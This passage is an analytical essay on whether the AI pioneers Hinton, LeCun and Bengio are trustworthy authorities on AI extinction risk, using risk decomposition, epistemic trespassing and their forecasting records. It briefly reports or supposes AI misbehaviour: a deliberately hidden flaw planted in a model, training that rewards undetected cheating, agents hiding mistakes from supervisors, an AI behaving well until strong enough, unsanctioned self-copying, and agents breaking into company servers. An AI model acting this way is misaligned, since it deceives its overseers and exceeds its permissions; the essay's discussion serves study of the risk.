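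An expert's knowledge of what remains unknown also goes out of date quickly. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. People who do this work every day are now better placed than Hinton to say exactly what is still unknown.

### Hinton's argument about digital intelligence

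Technical insight does more work in Hinton's argument that digital networks can share what they learn in a way that brains cannot. Suppose a thousand identical copies of a network each read a different book. Each copy computes how every weight should change to reduce its own error, L₁ for the first copy, L₂ for the second and so on. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies remain identical. For any weight w,

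(∂L₁/∂w + … + ∂L₁₀₀₀/∂w) ÷ 1000 = ∂/∂w [(L₁ + … + L₁₀₀₀) ÷ 1000]

The left side is the average of the thousand separate changes. The right side is the change a single network would make if it learned from all thousand books together.

In a model with a trillion weights, one exchange of weights passes on a trillion numbers, while a spoken sentence carries perhaps a few hundred bits of information. People can't exchange connection strengths because no two brains have the same connections. Digital networks also need matching weights to do this, so averaging a Clock network with a Pizza network would probably produce one that couldn't add.

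Hinton came to this conclusion through his own research. According to a comment under the LessWrong essay, he said in an interview that he had been working on a learning method a brain might plausibly use, and realised that backpropagation was going to be better than anything inspired by the brain. Someone who had not spent years looking for a rival to backpropagation would have had less reason to be impressed by it. Hinton also told CBS News that a chatbot has about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot knows far more.

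Companies already use this mechanism routinely when they train large models by running many copies on different chips and combining the results, and the models of late 2026 store more facts than any person knows. But the agents now in use mostly keep their weights fixed while they work. When several of them cooperate, they exchange messages and files, much as people do. They pool what they have learned, in Hinton's sense, only if the developer trains a new version on it, so for now the advantage belongs to the company. That would change if a system could copy and retrain itself without permission.

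If Hinton is right, AI can come to know more than people and improve faster than they do, and a model that runs on many computers will survive the destruction of one. That would make any danger from AI more urgent. It doesn't show that AI will act against people, since copies of a perfectly obedient system could share their weights just as easily.

### LeCun's argument about architecture

LeCun argues that language models lack something human-level intelligence requires. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed a design built around a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. A planner uses these predictions to compare sequences of actions and chooses the one whose outcome best meets the system's objective. A plain language model, by contrast, only predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

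One of his arguments is that mistakes accumulate. If each word has an independent 1% chance of taking an answer irretrievably off course, a 100-word answer stays on course with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 1,000-word answer with probability below one in 20,000. The weak point is the assumption that the model can't recover from these mistakes. If it notices and repairs 99 out of 100 of them, the chance of failure per word falls to 0.01%, and a 1,000-word answer succeeds about 90% of the time.

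LeCun also says that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, while a language model needs more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes and still learns about the physical world mostly from written descriptions. His point that models learn little from each example is compatible with Hinton's observation that chatbots hold an impressive amount of knowledge for each connection in their networks.

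The argument has fared badly as a claim about what language models can do. By late 2026, agents built on them could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more and had helped prove famous open conjectures, work that needs planning. Amodei also reports that Anthropic's researchers looked inside a model and traced it planning a rhyme while it wrote poetry. They found that it got from Dallas to Austin, the state capital, through an internal feature for Texas.

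Developers built these agents by extending language models, an approach LeCun had thought would be a dead end. He could fairly reply that the agents are no longer plain next-word predictors, because developers have added trial-and-error training, long reasoning and software tools. His point about learning from few examples is stronger, but it is less reassuring about risk, because a system that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if its owner can afford enough data and computing power.

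If LeCun is right that language models can't reach human level, the danger from superhuman AI would be further off unless somebody supplied the missing parts, which his company is trying to do. The machine it wants to build would search for the actions that best achieve its objective, and Bengio's argument about instrumental goals applies to machines of that kind. LeCun's answer is to build guardrails into the objective, so that the planner rejects any plan that breaks them.

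Guardrails would help only if the world model's predictions were accurate, and the world model would itself be a trained network. Suppose a planner controls a heater, must never let the room go above 25°, and gets its temperature from network B. If the second thermometer breaks, network B outputs 2° when the room is at 20°. The planner keeps heating and can push the room above 25° while its temperature estimate stays below the limit.

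### Does work from the 1980s to 2012 still inform?

In 2000, Collins told the physicist Barry Barish, who directed the gravitational-wave project LIGO, that experience with a 40-metre prototype could not teach him enough about noise in detectors four kilometres long. Collins had taken this argument from a dissatisfied LIGO scientist. According to the transcript in *Expertise Revisited I*, Barish replied that the prototype could already measure movements of roughly 10⁻¹⁹ metres, about as small as the large detectors would have to measure, so the rest was engineering. The large detectors later reached their planned sensitivity and, after an upgrade, detected gravitational waves in 2015.

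Barish could name the quantity that mattered and had measured it on the small machine. Some things carry over from early neural networks in the same way. Engineers still train networks by following the gradient of an error. The family-tree network learned a list of numbers for each word to predict a missing word, much as today's language models do on a larger scale. Anyone who worked on it has a sound basis for explaining how a model can learn concepts that nobody gave it.

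Working on the networks of 1986 and 2012 provided no experience of how AI agents behave when they can run code, pursue a task for hours or hide a mistake from a supervisor. Those networks only produced a word or a label. Bengio's current warnings draw mainly on recent experiments with agents, which he follows closely, so they would be just as strong if he had not worked on neural networks before 2020.

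The LessWrong essay criticizes the pioneers more harshly, arguing that they chose neural networks because they resembled the brain, whereas the networks probably succeed because they encode things in rich, high-dimensional representations (long lists of numbers). A reader objected that the brain's abilities may depend on the same property. Even if the essay is right about their motives in the 1970s and 1980s, the three men had decades afterwards to learn why their methods worked.

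The essay still recommends giving the pioneers more weight than most other sources. But it recommends giving any individual expert less weight on AI risk than on most other problems, because nobody can predict the course of AI the way physicists could predict the power of an atomic bomb. A friend of its author dismissed the risk until he heard Hinton in May 2023, and the author thinks he then changed his mind too sharply. The friend was right to believe that Hinton understood neural networks far better than he did, but he would have had equally good reason to believe the same of several thousand other researchers, most of whom he had never heard of.

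## What a judgement of extinction risk requires

Thousands of researchers, including the three pioneers, understand neural networks far better than the public does. That makes them authorities on extinction risk only if judging the risk depends mostly on understanding the technique. People who argue from credit take this for granted, but it can be checked by dividing the judgement into parts and asking who knows about each.

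### Four things that would have to happen

For AI to escape human control and kill everyone by a certain date, it would have to exceed human ability by then and act against human interests. People would have to fail to stop it, and the result would have to be extinction instead of a lesser disaster. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of these four events, each calculated assuming the earlier ones have happened.

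| What has to happen | Example | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human ability in the period | 0.8 | Machine learning researchers, chip engineers, economists, historians of technology |
| It acts against human interests | 0.4 | Machine learning and interpretability researchers, philosophers |
| People fail to stop it | 0.4 | Computer security specialists, political scientists, lawyers, people who study accidents |
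| Everyone dies | 0.5 | Epidemiologists, biologists, specialists in weapons and food supply |

With these numbers, which are only an illustration, the risk is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

Suppose someone accepts the estimates for ability and for acting against human interests, but has no idea whether people would fail to stop the AI or whether everyone would die. If both of those probabilities are 0.1, the risk is 0.32%. If both are 0.9, it is 26%, about eighty times as high. Because all four probabilities are multiplied together, ignorance about AI's abilities would make the estimate just as uncertain. But expertise in one factor can't make up for ignorance of another. Even an engineer who knew that AI would surpass people and act against their interests could say only that the risk was between 1% and 81%, given the same range for the other two probabilities.

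The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did a similar calculation in earnest. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six conditions, all to be met by 2070:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands what power would do for it (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look attractive but would seek power (40%).
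- Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith first published the report in 2021, and a year later his estimate had risen above 10%. When he used low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. His figures estimate the risk that people lose all their power, which they could survive, so they aren't estimates of extinction.

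In 2023, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, estimated the same six probabilities. They were more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive and be hard to make safe. But they put the chance of the trillion-dollar damage at 25%, compared with his 65%, and the chance that humanity would then lose power at 5%, compared with his 40%. Their overall estimate was about 1%. Carlsmith and the forecasters disagreed most about how a dangerous AI's effects would spread through the world, and knowledge of neural networks does little to settle that question.

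Dividing a judgement into steps can also distort it. Carlsmith warns that when people estimate the probability of a later step, they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments would presumably be struggling, and the next step would be more likely than it seems today. People are also reluctant to give any single step a probability close to 1, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate.

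A list of things that must go right has the opposite effect. If survival requires four safeguards to all work, and each has an independent 80% chance of working, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Neither list is wrong, but someone who has seen only one of them should be wary of trusting its answer because it looks reasonable.

The four-step example also leaves out misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI that pursues goals of its own from accidents and from people who use AI to kill, for instance by designing a pathogen. It cites an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. An estimate of the total risk would have to include these cases, and a biologist or chemist would know more about them than the inventor of a learning algorithm.

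### Would AI seek power, and could people stop it?

Whether AI would act against human interests is partly a technical question. Bengio's suggestion that training may reward systems for undetected cheating depends on knowing how training works. But much of the case that AI would act this way rests on the argument about instrumental goals, which philosophers can examine as well as engineers can.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. A stronger claim is that many kinds of agent would therefore pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away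 with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

The warnings of extinction require the strongest claim, but Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support only the weaker ones. Showing that AI will be misaligned isn't enough, since an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would also be misaligned. He makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which is meant to show that, in a certain sense, most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open.

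Some of Thorstad's evidence is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already old, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could tell what people would consider right, but not how it would behave as an agent with a task to finish. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month after the June 2026 version of his paper, but that doesn't refute him, because breaking into a company's servers is much less than seizing control of the world.

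People's ability to stop a dangerous AI depends heavily on politics. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and prompt recalls, new laws or international agreements. He points out that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, that people have refrained from cloning humans, and that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. But a careful company may lose business to a careless rival, and an AI with long-term aims might behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. Hinton's knowledge of backpropagation helps him explain why such an AI might be hard to detect, but it gives him no special insight into whether Congress would act after a disaster.

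Killing everyone is harder than killing a great many people. A plague that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied that an AI in full control could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors.

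If the Observatory is right, the chance that everyone dies depends heavily on how completely people have lost control, and nobody can estimate the two separately. But the reply is stronger for eventual extinction than for extinction by 2036, because an AI that took a thousand years to kill everyone would not make a ten-year forecast come true. The AI would also need a reason to kill people who no longer threatened it.

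### Forecasts of AI and beliefs about history

The pioneers seem best qualified to predict whether AI will exceed human ability, because that question is about their own technology. Fisher and Severini argue that even here, technical knowledge helps less than people suppose. They ask why some experts are sure AI will transform society while others doubt it, leaving aside whether AI will be good or bad. They trace the disagreement to three questions that no experiment can answer at present: whether something non-biological can be truly intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

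The belief that progress must accelerate is much older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. More recently the inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued that technology as a whole grows exponentially. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks such growth follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off.

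It is hard to tell from the early data who is right. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and grow at the same rate at first, but one doubles every year forever and the other has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Unlimited doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After four years the two differ by less than 2%, which a small measurement error could hide, but after fifteen one is more than thirty times the other. A forecaster in year 4 has to choose between them on other grounds, such as a theory about what limits growth. People who expect a ceiling can also get its level wrong. In 2005 Modis predicted that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

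Economists have evidence about limits on research progress. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years because new ideas get harder to find. The design of a neural network doesn't show whether AI researchers will make up for that decline. The economist Daron Acemoglu won't estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

Fisher and Severini therefore want governments to consult philosophers of history, science and technology, as well as epistemologists and political theorists. They also blame universities for the shortage of these scholars in the debate, because academics in these fields have often dismissed long-range questions about technology and left them to people in the industry.

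Their view has support from Hinton, whom they quote as saying that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in disposition and that he himself is "mildly depressed". He may have been half joking, but if temperament does decide whether someone is an optimist, listeners can learn more about Hinton than about AI from his warning.

Technical evidence has become more useful since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Agents can now do a day's skilled work and have helped to prove famous conjectures, so it is harder to doubt that machines can do what we ordinarily call thinking. In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and others published figures on how much of Anthropic's research AI now does. These figures bear directly on whether progress will accelerate, and only insiders could have supplied them, so they are a good reason to listen to technical experts about the next year or two. A forecast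 for 2040 still depends on which curve one assumes progress will follow. Fisher and Severini also do not show that historians would predict the future of technology any better than engineers do.

### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no such benefits, he accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses him as an example of someone competent in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks the relevant evidence or skills. Pauling's reputation made the mistake more harmful, and vitamin manufacturers helped pay for his campaign.

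Whether AI will cause human extinction is what Ballantyne calls a hybridized question, one that needs evidence or skills from several fields. His example is what killed the dinosaurs, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. Each can contribute a good deal and still be unqualified to give the whole answer. Almost everyone who gives an answer about AI and extinction is likewise trespassing, or making judgements outside their own field, though this is harder to notice than when a chemist gives medical advice.

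Ballantyne doesn't think experts should keep quiet about other fields. They may investigate whatever they like. But an expert who realises that he lacks another field's evidence or skills has a reason to be less confident in his answer, unless he has one of three defences:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer, as with astrology.
- The evidence from his own field settles the question.
- His skills carry over to the other field.

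Knowledge of neural networks doesn't settle whether governments will cooperate. Trespassers more often assume that their skills carry over, and Ballantyne reviews experiments on when this happens. When boys in Cincinnati shot an air gun at an underwater target, those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted better to a change in depth. But children in Brazil who could work out prices correctly while selling snacks in the street failed at similar sums on paper. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that he only had to add the two numbers.

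Skills carry over best between similar situations, and people who lack a track record in a new field can't easily tell whether their skills have carried over. Estimating how a company will behave under competition is very different from getting a network to recognise handwriting.

Hinton might instead say that he isn't ignoring any experts, because no field has a proven method for predicting extinction by AI. This is partly true, but political scientists have evidence about how states handle dangerous technologies, and epidemiologists know how plagues spread and end. The defence would also mean that Hinton has no reliable method himself. He shows the kind of modesty Ballantyne recommends when he says that nobody knows how to make a good estimate, but not when he says that 1% would be silly.

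In one respect, it is easier to dismiss the risk, as LeCun does, than to show that it is serious. He needs to show only that one of the four probabilities is close to zero, whereas someone warning of the risk has to show that none of them is. If LeCun could establish from his own research that AI won't exceed human ability in the period, he wouldn't need to know anything about politics or plagues.

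But LeCun doesn't rest his case on that, and his company is trying to build more capable machines. He relies on guardrails, competent engineering and the claim that AI will have no drive to dominate. He sensibly made the argument about dominance with Zador, a neuroscientist. His confidence in the engineering is also a judgement about how companies behave, since OpenAI did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in even though, as he says, a company could have.

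On jobs, LeCun has stated a rule much like Ballantyne's. In April 2026 he rejected an earlier warning from Amodei that AI could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs. "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic," he said, according to Business Today (2026), and he told people to listen to economists instead. He repeated the advice the next month in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), where he also said that reading about extinction had made some high school students depressed. By his own rule, that is a question for psychologists. He has nevertheless given a firm opinion on extinction itself without referring anyone to other specialists.

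The Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never shows that trespassing does more harm than good overall. The objection is fair, since outsiders sometimes see what a field has missed. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. They add that a justified trespasser must know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the specialists' opinions and the state of their debates very seriously.

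Ballantyne advises experts who trespass on other fields either to work with people from those fields or to make conditional claims, such as "if companies deploy agents they can't monitor, these failures will follow". Bengio has done the most of the three to follow this advice. He has retrained himself in safety research, and the *International AI Safety Report* that he chairs draws on scores of other experts. By Ballantyne's standard, the report's carefully divided verdict on loss of control deserves more trust than what Bengio says in interviews.

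### Do AI researchers know the arguments about AI risk?

Experts can speak outside their expertise without leaving computer science. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) complains about "wrong experts", distinguished AI researchers who dismiss the danger although they have never worked on safety. He says that someone who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go. Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who considers the risk very high, is criticising sceptics, but his point applies equally to AI researchers who warn of the danger without having studied safety.

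In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how well AI experts know the ideas behind the warnings. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Instrumental convergence is the standard name for the argument about instrumental goals. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Only 2% were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. So an expert can know machine learning very well without knowing one of the main arguments for extinction risk.

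Respondents who were less familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were more likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but the link is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among people who knew the term, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

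Familiarity may also follow from concern. Someone already worried about AI is more likely to read about it and pick up the vocabulary than someone who thinks the subject is nonsense. People who know many astrological terms are probably more inclined to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence for astrology. Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the term for the argument.

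In a small experiment, Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one should have had more effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

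In Field's survey, safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But all the safety researchers' averages are exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered these questions. If one of the seven had changed an answer from 1 to 5, the average would have risen by more than half a point. Most of the safety researchers also came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey, so they may have learned the same ideas from the same people.

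None of this explains the split between the pioneers. LeCun has publicly argued against instrumental convergence since 2019, so unfamiliarity with the idea can't explain his lack of concern. Other surveys of how likely researchers think extinction is are much larger, but Field's is more useful here because he asked researchers what they had read.

### When scientists judged the consequences of their own field

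In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a younger and much less famous physicist, read a report of the speech in *The Times*. Within weeks he had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

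People who warn about AI often tell this story. One of the texts Field gave his respondents was a Stuart Russell essay with "moonshine" in its title. The story is a good warning against trusting an eminent scientist who says that something can't happen. It also complicates the idea that experts go wrong mainly outside their own field, because Rutherford was talking about the nucleus, on which he was the greatest living authority.

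In June 1945, two months before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, Szilard and six other scientists on the project, led by James Franck, sent the government a report arguing that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the bomb for more than a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race much harder to prevent. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and an arms race followed. Nobody can say whether a demonstration would have prevented it, since the Soviet programme had already begun.

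People trained in other subjects wrote the Franck Report, a political forecast much of which came true. They did not claim authority on international policy, but wrote because secrecy had left very few people able to think about the problem. That same month, four physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reached the opposite conclusion about using the bomb. They too said that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems it raised. A politician who wanted to defer to the physicists would have had to choose between the two groups, much as listeners now have to choose between Hinton and LeCun.

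Biologists faced a similar decision in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a pioneer of the method, led a call in 1974 for a voluntary pause on some experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. They wanted riskier experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The United States government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience.

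No disaster occurred, perhaps because the precautions prevented one, or perhaps because there was little to prevent. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a pause, soon decided that the alarm had been a mistake. The participants kept mainly to laboratory safety, which they understood, and largely left out biological weapons, the part of the problem that depended most on politics. This narrower focus made agreement easier.

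Kary Mullis won a Nobel Prize in 1993 for inventing PCR, a way of copying tiny amounts of DNA until there is enough to study. Doctors use a form of it to measure how much HIV is in a patient's blood. Mullis denied that HIV causes AIDS, even after drugs that suppress the virus had sharply cut deaths from the disease. He understood PCR as well as anyone, but the cause of AIDS was a question for virologists and epidemiologists, and they had answered it. Critics of Robert Malone, an early mRNA researcher who later attacked the Covid vaccines, often compare him to Mullis.

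Mullis's case is only a limited guide to Hinton's, because Mullis rejected a conclusion that specialists had established with a mass of evidence. No comparable evidence exists about extinction by AI, so neither Hinton nor LeCun is contradicting settled science.

Szilard was right about the chain reaction, and the Franck Report was right about the arms race. Rutherford and Mullis were wrong, and nobody can say with confidence whether the judgement made at Asilomar was right. Even if the four clear cases were a random sample, two successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

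These examples are not a random sample, either. People remember Rutherford's remark because it was so badly wrong, and Szilard because he was so early. A writer could make pioneers look wise by adding Alexander Fleming, who warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, or foolish by adding Orville Wright, who had hoped that the aeroplane would make war practically impossible.

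To measure how often scientists correctly predict the consequences of techniques they invented, a researcher would have to choose the scientists by a fixed rule, such as everyone who won a certain prize for a new technique. She would then have to collect all their predictions, including the dull and forgotten ones, and score them without knowing who had made them. She would also need predictions about the same techniques from well-informed people who had invented nothing. If both groups were right 60% of the time, inventing a technique would not have made the scientists' predictions more accurate.

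## The pioneers' record as forecasters

The three pioneers' own predictions can be checked without a study that large, because some of them were about dates that have now passed or tests that have since been run.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters who want a fair test of their skill state a probability and wait to see whether the event happens. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

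| Stated chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Confident mistakes add a lot to the score, and forecasters do worse on average if they exaggerate their confidence. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 60% can expect a score of 0.24 if she says so, and a worse 0.33 if she claims 90%.

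A forecaster's score also depends on the exact wording of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), one of a series of surveys by a non-profit that studies forecasting, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. These problems are seven of the hardest in mathematics. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. In the non-profit's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the body that awards the prizes waits at least two years after a proof is published. AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, so the answer for 2027 should still be no. Anyone who foresaw the proof but overlooked the waiting period will score badly on that question.

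Many warnings about AI are too vague to score. In 2023, Bengio said that chatbots could rival nuclear bombs in as little as two years. He gave a timeframe but no probability, and "could" is compatible with any outcome.

Few of the pioneers' many public remarks include a date, a clear test and a probability. The table lists well-known predictions that have at least a date or a test. Critics often quote the pioneers' failed predictions, so a complete list would probably make the three look better. Some of the predictions are about capability (what AI will be able to do), and others are about social effects (what people and institutions will do in response).

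| Prediction | Kind | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Capability | 2021 or 2026 | Wrong for 2021 on a broad reading, close for 2026 |
| Hinton, 2016: radiologists are finished, so stop training them | Social effect | Same | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2022: a model trained only on text will never learn that an object moves with the table under it | Capability | No date, but one success refutes it | Wrong |
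| LeCun, 2025: in five years nobody sensible will build AI systems around today's kind of language model | Capability and social effect | January 2030 | Open |
| Bengio, before 2023: human-level AI is decades or centuries away | Capability | No clear date | Abandoned by Bengio |
| Bengio, 2023: superhuman AI will arrive in 5 to 20 years | Capability | 2028 to 2043 | Open |

### Hinton and the radiologists

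At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. The website of the podcast Data Skeptic quotes his prediction most fully. He said people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, though "it might be ten years". Gans, who was there, recalls that Bengio was on stage with Hinton and that nobody challenged Hinton.

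Gans separates Hinton's prediction about deep learning from his advice about training doctors. On a narrow reading, the prediction came true almost immediately. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most radiology models detect only one thing in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital.

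Radiologists have to read whatever images come in. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a broader test from 2026, in which researchers in India compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The models rated their confidence in each answer and could respond "I don't know", which scored zero. A confident right answer earned full points, and a confident wrong one lost the same number. The radiologists got 988.7 points out of a possible 2,000, and the best model got 758. On accuracy alone, the best model was nearly level with the radiologists. In the 2025 version of the test, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%, so newer models may have closed the gap by now.

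Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits Hinton with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds doctors' performance. His forecast is true for particular tasks. For the full range of cases, it is nearly true after ten years but was not true after five. If "completely obvious" means a 95% chance by 2021, his Brier score for the full range of cases is 0.90.

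His advice was worse than his prediction. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and average pay had reached $571,000. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rose by 55% between 2016 and 2025. AI spread through the profession at the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 radiology models, and Mousa cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists were using AI in 2024.

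One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited by Mousa, found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans. If AI took over all the reading, hospitals could treat the same number of patients with 64% of the radiologists. But if faster and cheaper scans led doctors to order 56% more, hospitals would need about as many radiologists as before, because 0.64 × 1.56 is about 1. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Radiologists worked faster, doctors ordered more scans, and nobody lost their job.

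Law and insurance also slow the automation of scan reading. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert, said in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the people making these predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Someone who understood radiology could have warned Hinton in 2016. By 2010, radiologists were reading about three-quarters of American mammograms with the help of older software that had done well in trials. Researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer.

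The pioneers' own experience may have misled them. LeCun has recalled that practically every phone was using deep learning for speech recognition within eighteen months of the first papers on it. But a phone company can replace its software overnight without approval from a regulator or an insurer.

In May 2025 Hinton admitted he had spoken too broadly. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been thinking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. This is a reasonable correction, but nobody can refute a prediction about direction that has no date. Timing is also central to his warning about AI, since he now thinks the danger may be ten years away or less.

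The forum post *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that radiology is too unusual to show what AI will do to other professions. It still concludes that offhand remarks from machine learning researchers "aren't reliable economic forecasts". That conclusion counts against Hinton's record as a forecaster, whatever AI does to other professions.

### LeCun and the limits of language models

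LeCun's best-known failed prediction is that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. In the January 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he argued that everyone knows this but no text explains it. ChatGPT, which had learned from text, came out ten months later and could answer questions of this kind. By 2025, ordinary chatbots could solve much harder puzzles about moving objects. They can handle variations that nobody had written down, although LeCun's defenders could say that later models had also been trained on pictures or on text about his example. If "never" means a 1% chance, his Brier score for this prediction is 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible.

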